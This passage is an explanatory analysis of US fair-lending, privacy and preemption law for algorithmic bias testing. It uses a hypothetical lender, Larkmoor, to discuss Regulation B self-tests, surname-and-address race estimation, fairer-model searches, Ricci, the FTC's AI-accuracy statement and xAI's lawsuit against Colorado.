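Regulation B generally prohibits a creditor from asking about the race, color, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant or anyone else in connection with a credit transaction. The ban covers business credit, so Larkmoor can't simply add an ethnicity question to its application form. The ban is meant to make it harder for loan officers to discriminate by keeping them from knowing an applicant's race. But it does little to stop a model from using postal code as a proxy for race, and it makes the resulting disparity harder for the company to see.

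The ban has several exceptions. Mortgage lenders must collect this information for certain home loans (CFPB, 2017). A manual from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, also lists exceptions for data that a court or enforcement agency requires and data for special-purpose credit programs. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, certain small-business lenders must record the ethnicity, race and sex of a borrower's principal owners, but this duty doesn't cover trade credit.

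The exception that could help Larkmoor is for *self-tests*, in which a creditor checks its own compliance. Larkmoor may ask owners about their ethnicity for a qualifying self-test if it tells them that answering is optional, that it is monitoring its compliance with federal credit law, and that the law prohibits it from using their answer or refusal to answer against them.

### Which tests stay confidential

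Congress gave self-tests a legal privilege in 1996 so that lenders wouldn't avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Congress also created a similar privilege under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Federal Reserve Board (1997).

The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes a test privileged only if it is voluntary and produces facts that Larkmoor couldn't get from its own credit records. Larkmoor must also design the test specifically to check compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, Larkmoor keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action.

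| Test | Privileged? |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor sends in fictitious applicants who differ only in ethnicity | Yes |
| It surveys past applicants about their ethnicity and compares their results | Probably |
| It estimates ethnicity from the names and addresses in its files | No |
| It runs a test that a state law or settlement requires | No |
| It runs a test to check compliance with New Jersey law | No |

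The privilege therefore discourages the most practical test. Larkmoor could estimate ethnicity from its files in an afternoon without contacting anyone, but Regulation B would not protect the results. A survey is slower and more intrusive, and many owners won't answer. State rules also make the privilege less useful, because any test they require is not voluntary.

The CFPB has dropped disparate impact from Regulation B. A disparity alone doesn't violate the new text, so a plaintiff could also argue that a test for disparities doesn't check compliance with federal law. If a court agreed, Larkmoor would lose the privilege and might also lose its permission to ask about ethnicity. It can reduce that risk by designing the test to detect disparate treatment, which the regulation still prohibits. For instance, it could check whether its credit manager, Owen Hale, overrides the model more often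 for white owners than for Latino owners with the same score.

### State consent rules and Maryland's stricter standard

State privacy laws treat racial and ethnic origin as sensitive data. In California, Utah and Iowa, people have to object if they want to limit its use, while the other states with such laws require consent first, according to the blog Privacy World (2026). CIPL (2025), a policy center connected to the law firm Hunton, notes that sensitive status usually brings extra duties regardless of the context or the risk of serious harm. A company can therefore need the same consent to check its prices for bias as to target advertising by race.

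Relying on consent can also skew the test. If shoppers who feel that Larkmoor has overcharged them are less likely to answer its survey, the results will make its prices look fairer than they are.

Maryland's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars a company from collecting or processing sensitive data unless this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the consumer requested. The limit applies even if the consumer consents, as an article on Mondaq confirms.

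Suppose Larkmoor has data on 40,000 Maryland shoppers, enough for the law to apply, and wants to know whether its pricing model charges Black shoppers more. Even an optional survey asking shoppers their race appears to violate the rule, because Larkmoor doesn't need that information to sell them a pan.

The Maryland law exempts "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination" from its ban on discriminatory uses of data. But Larkmoor needs an exemption from the separate strict-necessity clause, which has none for such testing.

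| Law | What it says about testing | What still limits the test |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | A creditor may ask about race for a qualifying self-test | The conditions above |
| Maryland's privacy law | Self-testing is exempt from the clause on discriminatory uses of data | The strict-necessity rule |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Self-testing did not count as algorithmic discrimination | The state replaced the act before it took effect |
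| Most other state privacy laws | Mostly general exceptions, such as legal compliance | Consent for sensitive data, in most states |

The exemption in the third row comes from a 2024 Colorado law (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that the law's replacement drops the obligations on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado companies therefore now have less need for the exemption and less reason to test.

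Larkmoor's best argument in Maryland is that it can't assess the risk of a racial disparity without measuring one. Another part of the same law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024), requires a company to assess each algorithm it uses for high-risk processing, which includes profiling with a reasonably foreseeable risk of an unlawful disparate impact. Under another provision, the act doesn't restrict a company's ability to comply with federal, state or local laws.

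That argument is reasonable but risky. Larkmoor would have to prove that the exception applies and that its use of the data is necessary and proportionate. The state could reply that a company can assess a risk without collecting data on anyone's race. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* predicts that enforcement by the attorney general will clarify how broadly the strictest provisions apply. Until April 2027, the state can give a company at least 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

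A safer method is to compare neighborhoods. If Larkmoor finds that it charges an average of $114 for a pan in mostly Black ZIP codes and $108 elsewhere, it has found a possible problem without assigning a race to anyone. But the comparison doesn't show whether Black and white shoppers in the same ZIP code pay different prices.

### Estimating ethnicity from a surname and an address

When companies and regulators can't ask about race, they often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). The method starts with the census's ethnic breakdown of people who share the person's surname, then adjusts it using census figures for the area where the person lives.

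The adjustment uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60 percent of people with an owner's surname are not Latino and 40 percent are. Suppose also that a Latino person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in her neighborhood:

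- Not Latino: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- Latino: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The total is 1.8, so the probabilities are 0.6 / 1.8 = one third and 1.2 / 1.8 = two thirds. Based on the surname alone, the owner was probably not Latino, but with the address included, the owner is probably Latino.

Many estimates are more certain. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403, in Santa Monica, California. The method estimates an 81 percent chance that this person is Hispanic and a 13 percent chance that they are white.

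Regulators have relied on such estimates in large cases. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties. They alleged that its policies let car dealers charge minority borrowers more. Because car lenders generally can't ask about race, the agencies estimated borrowers' race from their names and addresses.

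#### Where the estimates go wrong

The formula assumes that, within each ethnic group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives, which often isn't true. Vietnamese and Indian Americans, for example, have different surnames and often live in different places, but the census categories count both as Asian. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses this by adding data from state voter files on how common each surname is in each area.

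*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names. The accuracy of race estimates also varies by place. In *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), the typical error in estimating the white share of a voting precinct was 4.5 percentage points in Florida and 8.7 in California.

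The method also needs owners' home addresses, but Larkmoor's files contain only their restaurants' addresses. A Latino owner may run a restaurant in a mostly white business district.

#### What the errors do to a measured disparity

Errors about individuals don't simply cancel out in the average. Suppose 200 restaurant owners from one area apply to Larkmoor. Half have surnames that indicate an 80 percent chance of being Latino, and half have surnames that indicate a 20 percent chance, so there are 100 Latino owners and 100 others. The true approval rates under Larkmoor's model are 42 percent for the Latino owners and 60 percent for the others.

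Larkmoor can see only the approval rates for the two sets of surnames:

- Mostly Latino surnames: 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 60 = 45.6 percent
- Mostly other surnames: 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 60 = 56.4 percent

The usual approach counts each applicant partly in each group, weighted by the probabilities. This gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 45.6 + 0.2 × 56.4 = 47.8 percent for Latino applicants and 54.2 percent for others. The measured gap is then 6.5 points instead of the true 18, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.88 instead of 0.70, so Larkmoor would pass the four-fifths check it should have failed.

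McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) show in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the method generally understates real disparities too. They propose a correction that assumes a surname has no effect on the outcome once race, location and other known characteristics are taken into account. Under that assumption, Larkmoor in the example could calculate the true approval rates from the two rates it observes. If L and O are the true percentages for Latino owners and others, then 0.8L + 0.2O = 45.6 and 0.2L + 0.8O = 56.4. The only solution is L = 42 and O = 60, which gives the true gap of 18 percentage points.

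When McCartan and colleagues tested the correction on North Carolina voter records, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. The assumption may not fit credit decisions as well. It is plausible for a model that never reads names, but it fails if a credit manager treats Latino owners with Spanish surnames worse than Latino owners without them, which is the kind of bias a test should be able to find.

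Another common approach counts people as members of a group only if their estimated probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 80 percent. This can exaggerate a disparity. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, tried it on mortgage applications, using location to estimate race. The measured disparities were generally too large, and the size of the error depended heavily on the threshold. One reason for the overestimates is that people who pass the threshold tend to live in the most segregated neighborhoods, where applicants may be poorer or a model may penalize the location.

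Larkmoor should therefore calculate the gap in more than one way and report the range. It could also survey a few hundred owners, where the law allows, to see how often the estimates are right.

### Whether an estimate is sensitive data

In Colorado and Maryland, a company is unlikely to succeed in arguing that an estimate of a household customer's ethnicity doesn't "reveal" it. The argument would be that the estimate may be wrong and that the company never asked the person, as when Larkmoor estimates that an owner is two-thirds likely to be Latino without asking her.

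Colorado's privacy rules cover inferences that a company uses to indicate racial or ethnic origin. Larkmoor would need consent unless it met several conditions, including that the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that it deleted the inferences within 24 hours. A bias test could meet the deadline, since Larkmoor needs to keep only the totals, but few shoppers buying a pan would find it obvious that the seller is estimating their ethnicity.

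Maryland went further with an amendment in force since July 1, the General Assembly's *Data Privacy* (2026). According to Sourcepoint's *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban Targeted Food Pricing* (2026), the amendment also counts as sensitive any data that a company infers and uses to indicate a sensitive trait. The strict-necessity rule therefore applies to a trait estimated from a surname and address as well as to one reported in a survey. Deleting the estimate immediately doesn't avoid the rule, because the law counts analyzing data as processing it.

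Maryland's strict-necessity rule serves shoppers poorly. It rightly puts strict limits on companies that guess customers' ethnicity to decide what to charge them, but it puts the same limits on companies that do so to check whether their prices are unfair. Maryland could fix this by extending its self-testing exemption to cover the rule, on condition that companies keep the estimates away from staff who set prices and delete them after the test.

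Technology can enforce that kind of separation. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation* describes a method designed for LinkedIn that combines race estimates based on surnames and addresses with a small survey of members. The method uses encryption so that the people measuring bias don't see any individual's estimated race, and it adds random noise to the published totals. These safeguards reduce the privacy risk, but they don't remove the need for a legal basis.

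The restrictions matter less for Larkmoor's credit model. Regulation B prohibits asking about ethnicity but doesn't expressly prohibit estimating it, and the privacy laws of Colorado and Maryland don't protect restaurant owners who apply for business credit. California's law does protect them, so Larkmoor would have to tell Californian owners that it uses the estimates and might have to let them limit that use.

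### Searching for a fairer model

Once Larkmoor can measure a disparity, it can look for a model that does the same job with a smaller one. The simplest way is to try different inputs, such as the bank-balance data that replaced postal codes in the earlier example. Software can also search automatically by penalizing disparities during training:

total = prediction error + λ × approval gap

The software picks the model with the lowest total, which is the error plus λ (lambda) times the gap. Larkmoor chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy it will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose the current model has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.18, and an alternative has an error of 0.41 and a gap of 0.08. If λ is 0, only accuracy counts, so the software picks the current model. If λ is 0.2, the total is 0.436 for the current model and 0.426 for the alternative, so the software picks the alternative.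 The two models tie when λ is 0.1.

The software needs each past applicant's ethnicity, or an estimate of it, to calculate the gap, but the finished model doesn't need the ethnicity of new applicants.

#### What fairness costs

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that many models can predict an outcome about equally well while affecting racial groups differently, so there is good reason to expect fairer models to exist. They argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models, because developers are unlikely to find them by accident.

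Changing what a model predicts can sometimes reduce bias. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a model that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with similar needs. When the researchers trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, this difference in illness fell by 84 percent. Cost had been a bad measure of need, so the change did not sacrifice accuracy for fairness.

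Larkmoor could also reconsider what its model predicts. The model predicts whether a restaurant will pay more than 60 days late, but a restaurant that eventually pays in full costs Larkmoor far less than one that never pays. Predicting the amount of money lost might be better for the business, and it could narrow or widen the racial gap.

Equalizing results directly can be expensive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used about 300,000 credit scores from 2003 to compare several rules for approving loans:

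| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates for every racial group | 69.8% |

The last two rules used a different cut-off for each racial group, which US credit law prohibits. The profits also depend on the researchers' assumption that a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 82 percent. Still, the results show that the cost depends heavily on how a company defines fairness, but not that a modest improvement with one cut-off for everyone would be expensive.

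Hiding protected traits from developers can make models less fair. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated different legal rules using data from an international lender. Rules that prohibited the use of gender, like those in the United States, substantially increased gender discrimination and slightly reduced profit. Rebalancing the training data by gender reduced the discrimination but also reduced accuracy and profit by varying amounts. A lender can rebalance its data this way only if it knows or can estimate past applicants' gender.

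#### How much accuracy a company should give up

In 2020, the online lender Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. In its final report, in 2024, the firm said that it and Upstart had reached an impasse over how large a loss of accuracy would make a fairer alternative unacceptable.

The monitor asked whether the loss fell within the normal uncertainty in measuring a model's performance. That is a sensible starting point, because a company can't claim to need an advantage it can't reliably detect. But a small loss of accuracy could still cost a large lender millions of dollars, so a court would probably consider the money as well.

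The search can also make a model seem less biased than it is. If Larkmoor tries 200 models and picks the one with the smallest gap among last year's applicants, part of the improvement will be luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that comparisons are unreliable unless companies test models on data they didn't use to build them. Larkmoor should set aside a fifth of its records before the search and use them only to check the chosen model.

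### When a correction becomes disparate treatment

Suppose Larkmoor switches to the bank-balance model, which raises the approval rate for Latino-owned restaurants from 42 to 50 percent and lowers it for others from 60 to 58 percent. Hart's Diner, whose owner is white, would have qualified under the old model but fails under the new one. The owner learns that Larkmoor compared the models' racial results before choosing, and she argues that it refused her credit because of her race.

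The strongest precedent for her claim is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter successfully sued over New Haven's decision to discard a firefighter exam. Under the ruling, an employer can defend such a race-based decision only by showing a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact lawsuit.

The Court also said that employment law doesn't stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". That helps Larkmoor if it chose the new model before Hart's Diner applied. Its legal position would be much weaker if it had approved the diner, then rerun old applications to improve its figures and withdrawn the credit.

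#### The scholarly dispute

Primus (2010), in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, sets out three readings of *Ricci*. The broadest would treat any attempt to reduce a racial disparity as disparate treatment, which would threaten every search for a fairer model. Under another, courts could order such corrections but public employers couldn't make them on their own. The narrowest is that New Haven went wrong by taking something away from identifiable people who had studied for and passed the exam.

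Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many efforts to remove bias from a model aren't disparate treatment. A developer has to choose the data, the inputs and the outcome to predict, and nobody has a right to the results of a flawed version of the model. On this view, Hart's Diner had no right to the result it lost.

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, is more cautious about building a racial constraint into the training process. He treats this as a kind of affirmative action but concludes that the law leaves room for it. There is probably less room since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions. The CFPB cited that ruling when it restricted credit programs based on race, national origin or sex, according to an article on Mondaq (2026).

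*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) makes a strong technical argument against hidden corrections. It studies models that use a protected trait in training but not in decisions. In one simulated example, a hiring model that had to select more women but couldn't use gender when making decisions learned to favor long hair as a proxy. This helped some long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women.

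Larkmoor's λ penalty could do the same thing. If most Latino owners in its records bank with one local credit union, the software might reward having an account there even though that doesn't help predict late payment. A court could easily call the credit-union input an intentional proxy, which the new Regulation B still prohibits.

#### Safer and riskier corrections

Kim's argument is persuasive for changes that a company could defend without mentioning race. It is less convincing when race is the only reason for a change, because Hart's Diner could then show that it would have received credit if Larkmoor had ignored race.

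| Correction | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|
| Fix wrong records or choose a better outcome to predict | Low |
| Before launch, choose an equally good model with a smaller gap | Fairly low, but unsettled |
| Penalize the racial gap during training | Higher, especially if the model learns proxies |
| Withdraw approvals after seeing the racial results | High |
| Use different cut-offs for different groups | Very high; credit law directly prohibits it |

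Bank balances belong near the top of the table because they directly measure a restaurant's ability to pay. Larkmoor's weak point is that the new model earned $2,000 less than the old one in the comparison ($154,000 against $156,000). The diner's lawyer would say that only race can explain why Larkmoor gave up that money. Larkmoor shouldn't invent other reasons afterward, but it would have a good answer if its records from the time showed some, such as a difference too small to measure reliably or reasons for refusal that are easier to explain to applicants.

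Larkmoor also can't count on the defense that *Ricci* left open. That defense reconciles federal employment law's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. Section 1981 doesn't cover disparate impact, and Regulation B no longer does. A lender that made a race-based correction because it feared a lawsuit under New Jersey law might therefore have no defense under federal law.

The Mondaq article advises creditors to keep analyzing disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognize it. Measuring a gap between groups doesn't treat anyone differently, so the legal risk comes from how the company acts on the result.

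### Deletion requests and record-keeping duties

A bias test needs old applications, including the ones Larkmoor refused. Privacy laws let many people ask a company to delete their data, while credit and automated-decision laws require the company to keep some of it.

| Record | How long Larkmoor must keep it |
|---|---|
| Household credit application | 25 months after notice of the decision |
| Business credit application, in general | 12 months after notice |
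| Application for trade credit, or from a business with revenue above $1 million | 60 days after notice; 12 months if the applicant asks in writing for reasons or for the records to be kept |
| Credit self-test | 25 months after it is complete |
| Automated decision under Colorado's act | At least 3 years |
| Credit records relevant to a known investigation or lawsuit | Until the matter ends |

Regulation B sets the minimum periods for keeping credit records. Its 60-day minimum for trade credit is far too short for Larkmoor's purposes. People generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and four under Section 1981. If Larkmoor deleted every file after 60 days, it would have no records to test for bias and little evidence to defend itself with if sued.

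Suppose Mara Quinn, the caterer, lives in Oakland. Larkmoor refuses her credit in March, she asks in writing for the reasons, and in June she asks Larkmoor to delete her data. California's deletion right covers information Larkmoor collected from her, but not information it bought from a broker. Larkmoor can refuse to delete the application for now because federal law requires it to keep the file for 12 months.

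After that, Larkmoor needs another reason to keep the data. California law doesn't stop a company from keeping data to defend legal claims, so Larkmoor can probably keep the application, the score and Hale's notes until the deadline for lawsuits passes. It would struggle to justify keeping her browsing history, which had no part in the decision. It should also stop using the file for marketing or pricing, since the exception doesn't cover those uses.

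Maryland gives household shoppers a broader right to have their data deleted, covering data a company obtained about them as well as data they provided. The main exception is for records the law requires a company to keep. A company may also use data to prepare for or defend a legal claim, but it must prove that the exception applies and keep no more than it reasonably needs. A vague plan to test for bias probably wouldn't qualify.

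Deletion requests can distort a bias test. Suppose Larkmoor approved 42 of 100 Latino-owned restaurants and 60 percent of other restaurants, a gap of 18 points. If 20 of the 58 Latino-owned restaurants it refused then have their files deleted, only 80 files remain, and the approval rate appears to be 42 / 80, or 52.5 percent. If no one else asks for deletion, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points even though the model has not changed.

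Larkmoor can avoid this by calculating the totals for each group every month and keeping them after it deletes individual files, since anonymous totals generally aren't personal data. But it can't test a new model on old applications using only totals, so it should finish any such tests while it still has good grounds to keep the files.

### Test results as evidence in court

The federal self-test privilege keeps a qualifying test's results out of cases and investigations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but not out of a lawsuit brought only under a state's fair-lending law. If a state court orders Larkmoor to hand over the results, Larkmoor can ask for a protective order, and handing them over doesn't waive the federal privilege.

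Larkmoor loses the privilege for all the results if it voluntarily gives any of them to an applicant, an agency or the public, or uses any of them to defend itself against a federal credit-discrimination claim. It may share the results with an outside auditor, and it may offer credit to someone it wrongly refused as long as it doesn't reveal what the test found.

Many companies also hire lawyers to direct their tests. Attorney-client privilege can protect communications made to get legal advice, such as a memo on whether a disparity is unlawful, but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff who obtained Larkmoor's applications could hire an expert to estimate the applicants' ethnicity and calculate the same 18-point gap. Routine monitoring by Larkmoor's data team would be harder to protect than a single review that its lawyers requested.

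State assessments are more exposed to disclosure because companies write them to satisfy regulators. Maryland can demand an assessment during an investigation and use it to enforce its privacy law. The assessment is still exempt from public-records requests, and handing it over doesn't waive attorney-client privilege for any legal advice it contains.

The most damaging evidence is usually a bad result the company ignored, such as a test showing that the postal code caused most of the gap. Deleting the test after a complaint arrived would be worse, because a federal court can punish a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to preserve. Before running a test, Larkmoor should decide who will receive the results, who has authority to change the model, and how soon that person must act.

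## Conflicts between federal policy and state duties

Massachusetts expects lenders to test their models for disparate impact. The Trump administration wants to end disparate-impact liability and has argued in court that a Colorado law meant to prevent disparate impact was unconstitutional. Federal law usually hasn't overridden a company's state duties, because federal officials can oppose a state law without having the power to displace it.

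There are three situations to keep apart:

- Federal law forbids what a state requires. The state duty gives way.
- Federal law stops requiring something that a state still requires. The state duty stands.
- A federal agency disapproves of a state law but has no legal power to displace it. The state duty stands until Congress, a binding federal rule or a court removes it.

| Dispute | Where it belongs | Does the state duty stand? |
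|---|---|---|
| A state requirement that for-profit lenders reserve loans for minority owners (a hypothetical example) | Federal law forbids it | No |
| State disparate-impact claims against lenders | Federal rules have stopped recognizing such claims | Yes |
| State explanation duties when a lender used a credit report | Disputed; the Fair Credit Reporting Act may forbid some of them | Probably |
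| State laws that lead companies to change a model's outputs | The FTC disapproves | Yes |
| Colorado's act on automated decisions | The administration opposes such laws; a constitutional lawsuit is pending | Yes, but a court order blocks enforcement for now |

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. Binding agency rules can also displace state law if the agency acts within the power Congress gave it.

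In *express preemption*, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces, and courts interpret the wording. *Conflict preemption* applies even without such a clause, when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law or when the state law seriously obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

Courts rarely find it impossible to obey both federal and state law. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules defined maturity for Florida avocados by picking date and size, while California rejected avocados with less than 8 percent oil. The Supreme Court found no unavoidable conflict, because growers could meet both standards by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

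Obstacle cases are harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so the Court blocked a state claim that would have required an airbag. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for motorboats and decided not to require them. The Court let a widower sue under state law over a missing guard because the Coast Guard's decision didn't stop states from requiring guards.

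### The credit-reporting clause

The Fair Credit Reporting Act preserves state laws unless they are inconsistent with it, except on subjects covered by a list of its sections. No state may impose a requirement or prohibition "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" those sections. One covers the duties of a company that takes adverse action against a consumer, including the credit-report notice.

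Suppose Dana Ruiz, the mixer repairer, lives in Denver and asks Larkmoor for 60 days' credit. Larkmoor's model combines her personal credit file with Larkmoor's own records and rejects her request. Federal law requires Larkmoor to give her the credit-report notice. If Colorado's act protects business borrowers, Larkmoor must also explain the model's role, let her correct the data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

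Larkmoor could put both explanations in one letter, so it can obey both laws. Its best argument against the Colorado duties is the preemption clause, and that depends on how broadly a court defines the subject:

| State duty | If the subject is notice that a credit report counted against her | If the subject is everything a company owes after an adverse action |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the model's role | Stands | Displaced |
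| Correct Larkmoor's own records | Stands | Possibly displaced |
| Offer a human review | Stands | Possibly displaced |
| Avoid unlawful discrimination | Stands | Stands |

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau read the Fair Credit Reporting Act's preemption clause narrowly and concluded that states had substantial room to regulate credit reporting. It withdrew that reading in May 2025. In October 2025 it issued an interpretive rule saying that the act generally displaces state laws that touch on broad areas of credit reporting, reasoning that Congress wanted national standards.

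The new reading gives Larkmoor an argument but doesn't settle the case. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have to decide for themselves what a statute means. A federal appeals court rejected a broad reading in 2022, when credit bureaus challenged Maine's limits on reporting medical debt, and the ruling on Nevada's debt-collection law supports the same conclusion.

The bureau is right that "any subject matter" is broad language. But under its approach, Ruiz could lose her Colorado explanation because Larkmoor looked at her credit file, even though she would keep it if Larkmoor had used only its own records. A court would have good reason to avoid that odd result. Larkmoor should send the fuller letter, which costs far less than a test case.

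### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The task force can argue that a law is preempted, unconstitutional or, in the attorney general's view, "otherwise unlawful".

The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The review had to focus on laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, or that require disclosures that might violate the First Amendment. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order's main example was Colorado's 2024 AI act, which it said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

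States reply that an executive order can't preempt state law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said so days before the signing and added that Congress could preempt state law. The states are right, because a president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to change anyone else's legal duties. The Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that a state law isn't preempted just because it might upset federal enforcement priorities.

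The order reflects that limit, since it relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and a request for legislation. Losing broadband money might persuade a state to repeal a law, but Larkmoor would have to obey it until then.

### The FTC's theory of distorted outputs

The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC released a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until July 31. It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

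According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC assumes that people generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions and recommendations. A company that intentionally steers outputs away from what users reasonably expect may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state AI law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the targets as companies that distort outputs toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones.

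#### Whether a fairer model is a less truthful one

Suppose Larkmoor replaces postal codes with bank balances in its credit model. The old model gave one restaurant a 33 percent chance of paying seriously late, and the new one gives it 27 percent. The restaurant will either pay seriously late or it won't, so neither figure is its one true risk. A model's percentages are reliable if, for example, about 27 of every 100 restaurants it scores at 27 percent pay seriously late. Two models can both meet that standard and still give the same restaurant different scores.

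Choosing the fairer of two equally reliable models therefore does not distort the prediction. The FTC's theory would fit better if Larkmoor calculated 33 percent, subtracted six points because the owner was Latino, and presented 27 percent as its prediction, a practice federal credit law already prohibits.

A deception claim also requires someone who could have been misled. Applicants don't buy Larkmoor's score or use it to make decisions, but a company that licenses a score does. If Fernley Analytics advertised "the most accurate credit score available" after giving up some accuracy to narrow a racial gap, Larkmoor could fairly say that Fernley had misled it. Fernley could avoid the problem by disclosing the trade-off in its documentation.

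#### Whether the theory preempts anything

A company can usually obey both the FTC Act and a state law that calls for a less biased model, because disclosure can cure any deception. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, told the FTC in comments that it knew of no relevant state AI law that made it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. It thought the argument that state laws obstruct the FTC Act was even weaker.

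Commentators disagree about how much of a preemption argument the FTC makes. Steptoe sees a conflict-preemption theory that could substantially affect state AI laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, in Tech Policy Press, finds no meaningful argument that would free companies from those laws, but rather a fairly aggressive plan to regulate AI models. Before the proposal, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom warned in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) that the agency had little power to displace state law.

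Whichever reading is right, the statement can't override a state law by itself. Steptoe describes it as guidance, and the Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that an agency has no special authority to declare state law preempted unless Congress grants it. The FTC could still sue a company and ask a court to accept its theory. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk enforcement.

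*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed its law when the FTC criticized it. The replacement requires notices, corrections and reviews, but doesn't require companies to change a model's predictions.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It asked a federal court in Denver to block the state's 2024 AI act, which was due to take effect on June 30. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection.

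xAI's free-speech argument was that the act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would make developers abandon objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Its equal-protection argument concerned an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In xAI's view, the state was prohibiting some racial discrimination and approving the rest.

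#### The federal government joins

On April 24, the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado didn't oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. National Law Review calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

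The Justice Department argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while excusing discrimination that advanced diversity. According to the complaint, companies that monitor their models' results will find the disparities that most models produce and adjust the models by race to avoid liability, until eventually "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

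This claim doesn't depend on the executive order. If a court accepted it, the court would be holding that the Constitution forbids what Colorado required, which no agency statement can establish. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, expect that the Justice Department's involvement could encourage private companies to challenge other state AI laws.

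The argument was strong against the diversity exemption, which seemed to permit racial preferences that courts have become much less willing to allow. It was weaker against the duty to look for disparities. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that disparate-impact liability based only on statistics could push companies toward quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. But it upheld disparate-impact claims, relying on the requirement that plaintiffs trace the disparity to a specific policy.

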